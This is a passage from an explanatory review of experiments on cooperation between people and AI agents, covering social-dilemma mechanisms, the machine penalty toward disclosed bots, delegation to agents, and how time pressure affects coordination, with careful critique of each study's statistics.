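Tewolde and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether changing the game could make even selfish models cooperate, and they compared four mechanisms for doing so. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

- **Repetition:** After each round, there is an 80% chance of another with the same partner. Suppose the partner cooperates until someone defects, then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout earns 10 points on average and defecting throughout earns 7.
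- **Reputation:** Partners change every round, but players can see what their new partner did before.
- **Mediation:** Players can let a mediator move for them. A mediator might cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does, so using it is never worse than defecting.
- **Contracts:** Players can agree to payments that depend on their moves. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2 points, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 2, whatever the other player does.

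In theory, each mechanism can support full cooperation among selfish players, but the results varied widely. The table shows average payoffs across the four games, rescaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results when models that scored well gradually replaced those that scored badly.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
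|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models themselves had to propose and vote on the mediators and contracts, so the high scores also reflect their ability to design good ones. But repetition's result after selection is more impressive because, unlike mediators and contracts, it doesn't depend on something outside the game to carry out an agreement.

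Reputation did surprisingly little to support cooperation. To keep cooperating, players need to distinguish a partner who defected out of greed from one who was punishing a defector. Information about the partner's earlier partners should make this possible, but models cooperated less when they had it. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

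Selection doesn't always favour cooperation. In the donor game, players decide how much to give to others, and the recipient gains more than the giver loses. Anagnou and Salge describe a version by Vallinder and Hughes in which 12 copies of a model play 12 rounds. The higher-scoring half survive, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents, and often collapsed among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. When agents could spend resources to punish one another, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources.

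## Whether people treat artificial partners as group members

A mixed group can keep a shared rule only if its human members also apply the rule to the machines. People often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, which researchers call the **machine penalty**. This penalty is easy to mismeasure because a machine usually plays differently from a person, and people also know or suspect that it is a machine. Someone who stops cooperating with a bot may be reacting to selfish moves they would resent from anyone, or only to their belief that it is a bot.

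### Separating behaviour from belief

Researchers can separate these causes by varying them independently. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. About half played with a person and half with a bot, and about half of each group was told truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot.

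| Actual partner | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Bot | 160 people | 188 people |

People in the same column believe the same thing, so a difference between them comes from how their partners play, while differences within a row start with what people believe, since they all have the same kind of partner.

The bots ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with other people. Cooperation between people declined over the game but held steady with bots. People cooperated less when they thought their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. Disclosing that a partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the bots' advantage. People cooperated more with a bot that passed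 as human than with a real person. They cooperated less with a disclosed bot until late in the game, when cooperation between people had fallen to the same level.

The ten points include both people's first reaction to the label and the effects of how S++ adapted to it. S++ initially sets its target at the payoff for mutual cooperation and lowers the target when it earns less. Because people defected more against disclosed bots, those bots lowered their targets and became less likely to try for mutual cooperation, which gave people a further reason to defect.

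In rounds 2 and 3, people cooperated significantly less with supposed bots, even after the researchers accounted for the partner's earlier moves. In round 1, before the partner had done anything, the difference was small and not significant. The evidence is therefore stronger that people respond less generously to the same moves from a machine than that they start out intending to treat it worse, although the first-round estimate is too imprecise to rule out such an intention.

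Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues truthfully told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, and added that people do better if they treat the bot like a human. These participants behaved much like those who were told only that it was a bot.

### The deception this requires

The design requires researchers to lie to about half the participants about their partner, and it works only if those participants believe the lie. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues excluded ten people who couldn't recall what they had been told about their partner, along with their partners. This check can identify people who weren't paying attention, but not people who remembered the message and doubted it.

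The results also raise the question of whether bots outside the laboratory should be allowed to pass as human. A bot can't ask for permission without giving itself away, so Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people would have to agree on a general policy in advance. They compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, but acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the screen makes auditions fairer to musicians as well as more effective, whereas nobody owes a machine fair treatment. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that he would prefer people to have a right to know by default, at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

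### Fair agents and generous agents

People might cooperate with a machine because of how it behaves, even when they know it is a machine. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round. Before choosing, each player sent two messages, and afterwards each saw what the other had done. Some students played with other students, and the rest played with agents based on GPT-4 that the researchers had given one of three personas.

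The main results come from the half of the students who knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", with 144 students in each treatment. The last column shows how many standard deviations cooperation fell below the level between students.

| Persona | Instructions | Behaviour | Shortfall in students' cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Balance own and joint interests, slightly favouring its own | Mostly cooperated, occasionally broke promises | 0.11 (not significant) |
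| Cooperative | Help the partner | Almost always cooperated | 0.52 |
| Selfish | Maximise its own points | Mostly defected, often broke promises | 0.97 |

Students unsurprisingly defected against selfish agents, but they also cooperated less with cooperative agents than with human partners, even though they rated those agents as more trustworthy and likeable. Warmth made people prefer a partner in Coins, but here it wasn't enough to make them cooperate. Yasseri and colleagues suggest in their review that one reason may be that people expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to return the favour.

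Wang and colleagues propose that fair agents did better because they resembled people, who are willing to cooperate but ready to stop if others don't. Students also expected more cooperation from other students when the partners were fair agents than in any other treatment, including the humans-only one. Across the three personas, cooperation was highest with agents that broke a few promises. The personas also differed in what they wrote, so the broken promises may not have caused the cooperation, and the researchers describe the relationship as a correlation.

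The study also doesn't show that the label had stopped mattering, because fair agents differed from human partners in both behaviour and identity. Students reached more agreements to cooperate with fair agents than with one another, and rated the agents as fairer and more cooperative. Yet they broke their promises to fair agents more often than their promises to other students. The agents seem to have been better partners, and their good behaviour may have offset a remaining penalty for being labelled artificial, as it did for the bots that ran S++.

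Researchers could test this by telling some students that the fair agent was human. Wang and colleagues avoided such lies by telling the other half of the students only that they were playing with "intelligent machines or humans", and found the same main pattern. This wording is more honest, but it gives the researchers less control over what each student believed.

### Testing for equivalence

In the public goods experiment described in the first section, Mutzner and colleagues labelled the fourth player, always a bot, as either a human or an AI. They paired each label with each of the bot's three fixed strategies. They had predicted that the AI label would lower contributions, but it made no significant difference among the 236 participants in the final sample. This could mean that the label had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one.

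An ordinary test starts by assuming that there is no difference and asks whether the data contradict this. An **equivalence test** starts by assuming that there is a difference large enough to matter, and asks whether the data contradict *that*. The researchers first have to choose how large is large enough, and Mutzner and colleagues chose 5 of the 100 tokens. They estimated that people with an AI-labelled member gave 0.40 tokens less, with a standard error of 2.03, and tested this against each limit in turn:

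- Against a drop of 5 tokens: (−0.40 + 5) / 2.03 = 2.27
- Against a rise of 5 tokens: (−0.40 − 5) / 2.03 = −2.66

Both results are further from zero than the required 1.65 or so, which rules out a difference of 5 tokens or more in either direction. The same calculation gives a 90% confidence interval from −3.75 to 2.95. The researchers hadn't planned this test when they registered the study, so they could have picked a convenient limit after seeing the data. But any limit above 3.75 tokens would have led to the same conclusion.

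The result for fair agents would probably fail such a test. Five tokens equal about 0.24 standard deviations of participants' average contributions. With 144 students per treatment, a shortfall of 0.11 standard deviations has a 90% interval of very roughly −0.30 to 0.08, so the true shortfall could be larger than 0.24. Wang and colleagues have good evidence that fair agents did better than the other two personas, but weaker evidence that they did as well as people.

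The estimate of 0.40 tokens could understate the effect of the AI label because the statistical model adjusts for what the participant and the others gave in the previous round. If the label made people give less at the start, and they then stuck to the lower amount out of habit, the model would attribute much of the later shortfall to habit instead of the label. Average contributions without this adjustment also differed by only a few tokens, but the limit of 5 tokens applies to the adjusted figure.

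### When one person leaves

Experiments with live groups lose people faster than experiments with individuals. Mutzner and colleagues had to end the game for a whole group if one member left. If each person has an 8% chance of leaving, a group of three stays complete with probability 0.92³, or about 78%, so about 22% of groups are lost. In the experiment, 310 people began and 246 finished the public goods game. The loss of these 64 people may have been caused by little more than 20 who chose to leave.

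Those decisions could also bias the results. If people who dislike playing with an AI are more likely to quit, and the study loses their whole group when they do, the remaining groups will look more tolerant of machines than people in general. Researchers should therefore report how many groups they lost under each label, as well as how many people they kept.

Members of the same group also influence one another. If one person gives generously and the other two follow, their decisions are not three independent observations. Mutzner and colleagues count about 40 independent observations in each of their six conditions, but these are individual people from about 13 or 14 groups per condition. Their model allows for repeated decisions by the same person but not for similarity between members of a group.

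Under the standard correction for groups of three, a correlation of *r* between members multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 2*r*). If *r* is 0.3, the standard error rises from 2.03 to about 2.57, and the equivalence test still succeeds. If *r* is 0.5, it rises to 2.87, and the test narrowly fails.

### Does the group total hide the machine?

Participants saw only the group's total, which partly hid the bot's strategy. Mutzner and colleagues think this also helps explain why the label made no difference, since participants had nothing to blame or reward the AI for.

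This can't be the whole explanation, because the total still depended heavily on the bot's strategy. If three people give 40 tokens each, the total is 220 with a bot that gives everything and 120 with one that gives nothing. Participants could easily see that difference without knowing who had caused it, but the bot's strategy barely affected what they gave. People in this experiment responded weakly to the group as a whole, so we should expect a weak response to one member's label too.

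The make-up of the group may also explain the result. In a two-player game, the machine receives the entire benefit of a person's cooperation. Here, two of the three partners who would gain from a contribution were human, so someone who cared nothing for the AI still had most of the usual reasons to give. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues that found a machine penalty in groups, but its participants believed that all their partners were machines. Combining punishment with rewards removed that penalty, but punishment alone didn't.

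Researchers could test which explanation is right by varying whether group members see only the total or each member's contribution, and whether the group includes one AI or three. The existing experiment shows that a single AI-labelled member does not necessarily disrupt a mostly human group, at least when nobody can see what it does.

It doesn't show that people regarded the AI as a full member. In the survey afterwards, participants described it as trustworthy, fair and part of the team, but more as a tool than as a teammate. Their views on how much a member should give, measured with the Krupka–Weber task, were almost the same under both labels. So was their behaviour in a single prisoner's dilemma with a member of the group after the main game. (There was deception here too: the partner's move was always a simulated "cooperate". Asked at the end, 44 participants said they had doubted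 the description of their group, but leaving them out didn't change the main result.)

### When other people may be using AI

People may also behave differently when an AI is involved in a human partner's decision. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) used a series of two-player games in an online experiment with 3,552 people. When an AI made the decision for the partner, people were less fair, trusting and cooperative, and they coordinated less well.

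Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested a less direct influence. Their participants played a public goods game once, in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. In both main conditions, participants were told they could not use AI. In one, they knew that everyone else in the group had been told the same. In the other, they knew that some members might use AI to help them decide. Average contributions were 9.53 tokens in the first condition and 7.39 in the second, a drop of 22%.

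The researchers did this without lying by including a third condition, in which participants really could use AI, and mixing those participants into groups with people from the second. The evidence for the drop is modest. With about 80 people per condition, the result was significant at the usual 5% level in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but it wouldn't have been in a two-sided test.

Participants' beliefs suggest a possible cause. Those whose partners might use AI expected others to contribute only slightly less (7.28 tokens instead of 7.79, not a significant difference), but they thought others would consider a much lower contribution *appropriate* (6.61 instead of 8.64). Normative expectations therefore changed more clearly than empirical ones. These participants also felt less close to the other members (about 5 on an 11-point scale instead of 6.2), which fits the earlier finding that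 people were less willing to adopt a description they attributed to an AI. But the researchers measured beliefs and closeness after the decisions, so neither is an established cause.

The same people then played a *weakest-link game*, in which each member puts up to 20 hours into a joint project and the least hard-working member determines what everyone gets back:

payoff = 20 − own hours + 1.6 × (lowest hours in the group).

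If all four players put in 20 hours, each earns 32. If one puts in nothing while the others put in 20, those three earn nothing. Free-riding brings no reward in this game, so Atella-Suri and Kube predicted that AI advice would reassure players by showing the others that high effort pays. Instead, average effort fell from 12.62 hours to 10.4.

Knowing that a colleague has asked an AI doesn't help much in predicting what the colleague will do, so people had some reason to be unsure. The researchers asked each of two chatbots for advice 100 times per game. In the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and everything 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT mostly recommended no effort and Gemini almost always recommended the maximum.

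Another possible explanation is that participants in the second condition resented the unequal rule more than the AI, since they were barred from something that others might be allowed to use. A control group in which some members could use a calculator or ask a friend would help to separate the two explanations. The results also differ in one respect from those of Dvorak and colleagues. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, people in that experiment changed their behaviour only when they knew about the AI's role, not when they were unsure whether they faced a person or an AI.

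### Bots that change who meets whom

All these results concern how people respond to a machine as a partner, but a machine can also affect cooperation by changing which people interact. Shirado and Christakis tested this with 1,024 people in 64 networks of 16 (*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, 2020).

In each of 30 rounds, a player chose whether to pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike, so they couldn't punish a defector without also hurting their cooperative neighbours. After each round, one player in each of a few randomly chosen pairs could make or break the connection between them.

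In most conditions, the researchers then added 16 bots, each connected to one person. Some bots only played the game, either always cooperating or copying their neighbour's last move. Others always cooperated and also gave their neighbour an extra chance to change a connection with another person. The table shows the share of people who cooperated, averaged over eight networks per condition.

| Bots' offer | First round | Last round |
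|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Make or break a connection with someone chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Connect to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Break a connection with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that only played the game didn't prevent the usual decline in cooperation. Introducing people to cooperators didn't help either, because it let defectors connect to cooperators and benefit without cooperating themselves. Helping people cut ties with defectors prevented the decline because people were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did. Cooperators gradually formed clusters, where they earned more than defectors.

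The rise from 60.4% to 79.4% comes from only eight networks, or 128 people. However, the researchers counted each network as one observation when they compared the first and last rounds (p = 0.020), so they didn't treat members of the same network as independent. All three kinds of offer gave people the same number of extra chances to change connections, so those chances alone can't explain why the results differed between offers.

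People in these conditions didn't know that bots were present. In another eight networks, the researchers revealed which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them, and the bots that helped people drop defectors still worked. These bots may have avoided the penalty because people only had to accept a chance to leave someone they could see had defected, without having to trust the bots or return their favours.

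### Sending an agent to play instead

Agents can also play on people's behalf. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a game where six players start with 40 units each and give 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group gives at least 120 in total, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it all.

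If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each has a 10% chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average. The group does better by reaching the target, but each player would like the others to pay for it.

| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six agents, each chosen by a person from five options | 15 | 87% |
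| Six agents, each configured by a person | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

The researchers suggest that delegation helps because people commit to a plan before anyone can disappoint them. But there were few groups. If two more of the 12 human groups had succeeded, their success rate would have been 83%.

In the mixed groups, the agents came from groups that had reached the target, and they gave slightly more than the people did. Yet 80% of the people in failed groups thought humans had given more, compared with 48% in successful groups. Most participants couldn't tell which members were agents, so they seem to have blamed the machines for the failure without evidence. However, only 15 people were in failed groups.

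A larger study didn't confirm that delegation makes groups more successful. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 115 groups of four played for a target of 80 units, with a 50% risk of loss if they missed it. At that risk, a player who gives nothing in a group that fails keeps 20 units on average, the same as a player who gives a fair share in a group that succeeds, so groups had less reason to try. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups that delegated reached the target (59%), compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves (84%).

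Groups that delegated had trouble hitting the target precisely, but their members weren't more selfish. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4 units per round, groups that delegated gave significantly more than the others. People who play for themselves can adjust as they see the total approaching 80, but an agent keeps to its program, so some groups gave far too much and others narrowly missed. When players could choose any whole number from 0 to 4, groups that delegated gave about as much as the others but reached the target significantly less often.

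Terrucha and colleagues then ran a second, unannounced game and let those who had delegated reprogram their agents. After failing in the first game, people who had delegated raised their contributions, whereas groups that had played for themselves and failed tended to give less than those that had succeeded. Delegation may therefore help people keep trying after a failure. But it didn't make groups more likely to succeed in the second game, because nobody could correct an agent once play had begun.

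## Cooperation under time pressure

Much of what keeps cooperation going takes time. Players have to agree who goes first, notice when a partner needs help, and work out who caused a failure. Time can run short in three ways, and each affects these activities differently:

- **A deadline on each decision** limits how long a player can think before choosing. It leaves little time to ask about others' plans or check their work, but players may still be able to talk between decisions, and the rules can still set the order of turns.
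- **A world that moves while players think** makes waiting a choice with consequences. A message can arrive too late to be useful, and players often settle who goes first by moving or holding back. They can also learn from when others act.
- **A limit on the whole task** lets players decide how to spend the time. They can talk at length or go and check on a teammate, but every minute comes out of the time for the work itself.

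Asiala and colleagues list adjustable time pressure among the features that make a testbed useful. Many games combine several time limits, so researchers need to report which one they changed.

### Do people cooperate more when hurried?

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed that people cooperate intuitively and become more selfish when they stop to think. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* summarises their reasoning that people develop a habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, and need time to notice when selfishness would benefit them more. In one of their experiments, people played a public goods game in groups of four. Those who had to decide within 10 seconds contributed more than those who had to wait at least that long.

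In 2017, a project led by Samantha Bouwmeester combined 21 replications of this experiment from different laboratories. With everyone included, hurried people gave about 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait. But roughly two-thirds of the hurried people had missed the deadline. When the researchers left out everyone who broke the time limits, as the original analysis had done, hurried people gave about 10 percentage points more.

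Dropping people who miss the deadline can make hurried people look more generous even if hurrying has no effect. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 60% of their money, while the other half decide slowly and give 40%. Anyone can obey an instruction to wait, so the people told to wait give 50% on average. If the slow people in the hurried group miss the deadline and the researchers drop them, those who remain give 60%, which is 10 points more than the people who waited.

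The replication therefore gives no evidence that hurrying makes people more generous, but it was a weak test because so many people missed the deadline. *Is intuition really cooperative?* describes an experiment designed to solve this problem, in which time pressure did increase cooperation. It also notes that 12 of 27 earlier studies came from groups unconnected with the original researchers, and none of those 12 found a positive effect.

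Other results suggest that any effect of time pressure depends heavily on the setting. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that time pressure increased cooperation when they presented the public goods game as a competition, but not when they used the usual cooperative wording. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports a study of 837 people in which those who had to choose extremely quickly were more selfish than those who had to stop and think. In *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs*, people who decided faster contributed more, though according to the title this pattern holds only for people who already value others' gains. People may also decide faster because they are surer of their choice, so this correlation is weak evidence about the effect of a deadline.

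This evidence does not justify a general claim that haste makes people cooperative. The experiments also involve a single private choice, so they can't show how haste affects players who need to watch and respond to one another.

### Robot cars on a collision course

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 150 pairs of people used the internet to drive toy-sized robot cars towards each other. The cars shared a single road, which each driver saw through a camera on their own car. A driver could swerve off the road to let the other pass, but this cut the car's speed by 75%. The bonus for a round fell steadily from $1.50 until the driver reached the far end. Drivers who crashed or took longer than 30 seconds got nothing. Each pair played ten rounds.

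The main experiment used 120 of the pairs, 15 in each of eight conditions. Both cars in a pair had the same equipment, and both drivers knew what it was:

- **Manual** cars only gave a warning when they got close to each other.
- Cars with **automatic braking** also stopped once at a fixed distance.
- Cars with **automatic steering** swerved off the road by themselves if they kept approaching after the warning.
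- Cars with **both** stopped once, then slowed down and swerved if they still got closer.

In half the pairs, drivers could also send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which appeared only while the receiver's camera was facing the sender's car. The researchers counted a round as turn-taking if it belonged to a sequence in which the two drivers alternated in giving way.

| Equipment | Turn-taking without messages | Turn-taking with messages | How often drivers sent a message, if they could |
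|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% | 42.3% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% | 17.7% |

Each condition had 150 rounds, so messages raised turn-taking in manual cars from eight rounds to about 37. To start taking turns, one driver has to give way and the other has to give way in a later round. Swerving slowly and at a distance made the first driver's attempt to give way more likely to work, because the other driver had time to see it and carry on straight. Exchanging messages made the other driver more likely to give way in return.

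Automatic braking helped with the initial concession by slowing the cars down. Without messages, it raised the share of rounds in which just one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%. Automatic steering made both steps harder. Drivers no longer feared a head-on crash, so they approached faster, and in 96 to 97% of cases they had not swerved by the time of the warning. Although the 30-second limit was the same in every condition, the higher speed left drivers less time to communicate, and messages often failed to arrive because the cars had already passed each other.

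### What the steering did to the payoffs

Shirado and colleagues model manual driving as a game of Chicken. Let *b* be the value of driving the whole road without obstruction, *c* the cost of swerving by hand and *c\** the cost when the car swerves by itself. With *b* = 10, *c* = 3 and *c\** = 2, the payoffs under automatic steering are as follows, with your payoff first in each cell:

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
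|---|---|---|
| **You go straight** | 8, 8 | 10, 7 |
| **You swerve** | 7, 10 | 7, 7 |

In manual cars, the top left cell, where both drivers go straight, would be 0, 0 because the cars would crash. With automatic steering, going straight earns 8 instead of 7 if the other driver goes straight, and 10 instead of 7 if the other driver swerves. Going straight therefore dominates swerving. Yet two drivers who take turns going straight while the other swerves each get 10 in one round and 7 in the next. Their average is 8.5, more than the 8 each gets if both always go straight.

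This game is not a prisoner's dilemma, although Shirado and colleagues call it one. In a prisoner's dilemma, players earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, but here each player earns 7 if both swerve and 8 if both go straight. Changing the numbers would not make it a prisoner's dilemma, because going straight dominates only if *c\** is no larger than *c*, and then players always earn at least as much when both go straight as when both swerve.

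Drivers who always go straight can lose only the extra gain from taking turns. Drivers earn *b* − *c*/2 on average by taking turns and *b* − *c\** by going straight, so taking turns is better only if *c\** is more than half of *c*. If *c\** were 1 in this example, both drivers would earn 9 by going straight and would have no reason to take turns.

Automatic steering also makes giving way more of a sacrifice. In a manual car, a driver who expects the other to go straight earns 7 points by swerving and 0 by going straight, so giving way is the selfish choice. Under automatic steering, the same driver gives up a point by swerving and benefits only if the other driver gives way in return later.

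When messages were available, drivers with automatic steering still earned more per round on average ($0.654) than drivers of manual cars ($0.558). They also earned more than drivers in other conditions who succeeded in taking turns. Losing turn-taking therefore didn't reduce earnings, although drivers were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them, regardless of how much they earned.

The cars with both kinds of equipment provide better evidence that something other than payoffs discouraged turn-taking. Swerving automatically in those cars cost more than swerving by hand, so taking turns was the most profitable pattern, as it was in manual cars. Yet even with messages, drivers took turns in only 5.3% of rounds. Shirado and colleagues suggest that automatic steering weakened drivers' sense of facing a joint problem. But these drivers also had less to lose by failing to coordinate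 than drivers of manual cars did. If *c\** were 5, two drivers who both went straight would earn 5 each instead of crashing and earning 0.

### After the steering was switched off

The other 30 pairs could all send messages. After the fifth round, the researchers switched automatic steering on for half of them and off for the other half, and told the drivers. Drivers who gained the steering soon gave way less often, drove faster and sent fewer messages. Those who lost it largely carried on as before, with no significant change in their driving or messaging. The share of rounds in which just one driver gave way also did not rise significantly compared with pairs who kept the steering (p = 0.83).

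Shirado and colleagues conclude that the effects of automatic steering can persist after the system is removed. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from 15 pairs over five rounds. These drivers had used automatic steering from the start, so they had no established habit of turn-taking to recover. Comparing their last five rounds with the first five rounds of pairs in manual cars would help show whether the steering had a lasting effect or only delayed when drivers began learning to take turns.

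### When waiting is the message

Players who can't talk may still learn from how long a partner waits. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) studies this with a two-player version of *The Mind*, a cooperative card game. Each player holds cards numbered between 1 and 100, and together they must play all their cards in ascending order without communicating. Nobody has a set turn. If the last card played was 20 and a player's lowest is 40, they must judge how long to wait in case their partner holds a card in between.

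One simple strategy is to wait in proportion to the gap. At half a second per number, the player would wait 10 seconds before playing the 40. This works well only if both players use the same tempo, so they may need to adjust it after each card:

new tempo = 0.7 × old tempo + 0.3 × observed tempo.

If a partner takes 8 seconds to play a card that is 10 higher than the last, the observed tempo is 0.8 seconds per number, and the new tempo is 0.59.

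A Bayesian player also learns from the partner's waiting, since each second without a card makes it less likely that the partner holds a low one. In this experiment, Bayesian partners played as soon as they were at least 85% confident that their card was the lowest.

Yang and colleagues had 150 people play with artificial partners that used different strategies. A Bayesian strategy best described the behaviour of both people and the most advanced language models. These models succeeded at least as often as people, but people adapted more to their partner during the game.

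The researchers asked the text-only models for decisions at simulated time steps, so the models had an advantage they wouldn't have in a live game. A partner waiting in real time could have mistaken the seconds a model spent computing for a sign that it held a high card.

### Correcting the wrong decision

Time pressure can also make it harder to check advice. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied people who commanded five aircraft in a simulated naval battle. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. The player then had 30 seconds to decide while the battle continued. A game lasted at most seven minutes, so it combined all three kinds of time pressure. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six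 games.

Neither adviser gave ideal advice. The defence adviser recommended sending several aircraft together as soon as the enemy arrived, but players tended to score higher when they sent them later and more gradually. The timing of attacks mattered less.

After a bad game, people who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even if they kept the same defensive strategy. After a good game, they were more likely to keep the same timing. People also moved towards more cautious strategies after very bad games, although holding back on defence would have helped more. Parakh and Feigh conclude that people had trouble working out which decisions, and which adviser's recommendations, had caused the loss. This was difficult because players saw the result only after a long series of connected decisions.

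This conclusion is inferred from what people did, not from asking them whom they blamed. The two advisers' recommendations also competed for the same five aircraft. Delaying an attack kept aircraft available for defence, so someone who correctly saw that the defence had failed might still have chosen to attack later. The screen at the end of each game also showed every negative score as zero, which made it harder to learn from a loss. Everyone played with a 30-second deadline, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem came from haste and how much from the delay in seeing results.

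### Search and rescue with a limited mission

When the time limit applies only to the task as a whole, a team can decide when to stop and talk. Teams had this freedom in ASIST (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its researchers built search-and-rescue missions in the video game *Minecraft* to study whether artificial agents could understand and assist human teams.

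An early version had one player and a ten-minute limit. Huang and colleagues (2023) had 57 people search a damaged building with 24 low-risk and 10 high-risk victims. Rescuing a low-risk victim took 7.5 seconds and earned 10 points, while rescuing a high-risk one took 15 seconds and earned 30. High-risk victims were therefore worth 2 points per second of treatment, compared with about 1.3 for the others, but they died five minutes into the mission. Treating all ten took two and a half minutes, leaving another two and a half to find and reach them. Some players had not learned how much each victim was worth. The researchers tested whether artificial agents and human observers could infer what a player knew and predict which type of victim the player would rescue next.

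In a later study, known as Study 3, each three-person team had a medic to treat victims, an engineer to clear obstacles and a transporter to move victims (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath, 2025, *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue*). Each team played two 17-minute trials, which began with two minutes of planning at the entrance. Teams had one of six AI advisers, a human adviser or no adviser.

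*TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 222 trials by 111 teams to find out what the advisers changed. An algorithm identified the topics discussed and sorted the trials into eight groups by their patterns of talk. The groups' average scores ranged from 421 to 635. The earlier analysis had found that teams in the lowest-scoring group were often inactive and that their members contributed unevenly to the conversation.

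The researchers could predict a trial's group with 47% accuracy from only the first tenth of its transcript, compared with 16% for always guessing the largest group. Most teams changed their pattern of talk soon afterwards, when planning ended and the search began. An adviser that judged a team only by its planning would therefore miss much of what happened during the search.

All six AI advisers were associated with changes in how teams moved between these communication patterns, compared with teams that had no adviser. The human adviser made no detectable difference (p = 0.31), though the researchers note that a larger study might find one. The changes were not always improvements. After the University of Southern California's AI adviser intervened, teams moved to a higher-scoring pattern 32.5% of the time and to a lower-scoring one 20% of the time, compared with 30.7% and 25.2% for the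 human adviser. With the other five AI advisers, teams moved to a lower-scoring pattern slightly more often than to a higher-scoring one.

The Southern California adviser's lead is weak evidence that it was the best. Its teams used low-scoring patterns more often than teams in any other condition, so they had more room to improve. (Several of the researchers also work at that university.) Teams without an adviser mostly used high-scoring patterns, which Jalal-Kamali and colleagues attribute to stronger teams having ended up in that condition. However, they judged team quality by talk during the trials, when the advisers were already active. The data would also fit the explanation that advisers distracted their teams. Comparing teams' performance in training would better distinguish these explanations.

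The researchers also analysed a bomb-disposal game in which teams could talk only when they met at a shop to plan, but could return there as often as they liked. Patterns of talk accounted for 44% of the variation in scores, compared with 18.5% in the search-and-rescue game. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues suggest that the 17-minute limit pushed rescue teams to act quickly, which left less room for differences in how they planned. But the games differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the time limit.

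### Slow models in a fast kitchen

A language model that gives good advice can still be a poor player if the game moves on before it answers. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, tested this by having models play single-player games, such as *Snake* and *Tetris*, both with the game paused during each response and with it running. When the games were paused, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did better than a faster model, Jev, in five of six types of game. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds to respond, and Jev about half a second.

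In a shared kitchen, a slow player can also hold up its partner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, used a harder version of Overcooked in which players make burgers, beef can burn and orders expire. The game advances every quarter of a second. To measure the effect of delay, they first had language models play alone and choose each task, such as preparing an ingredient or serving a burger:

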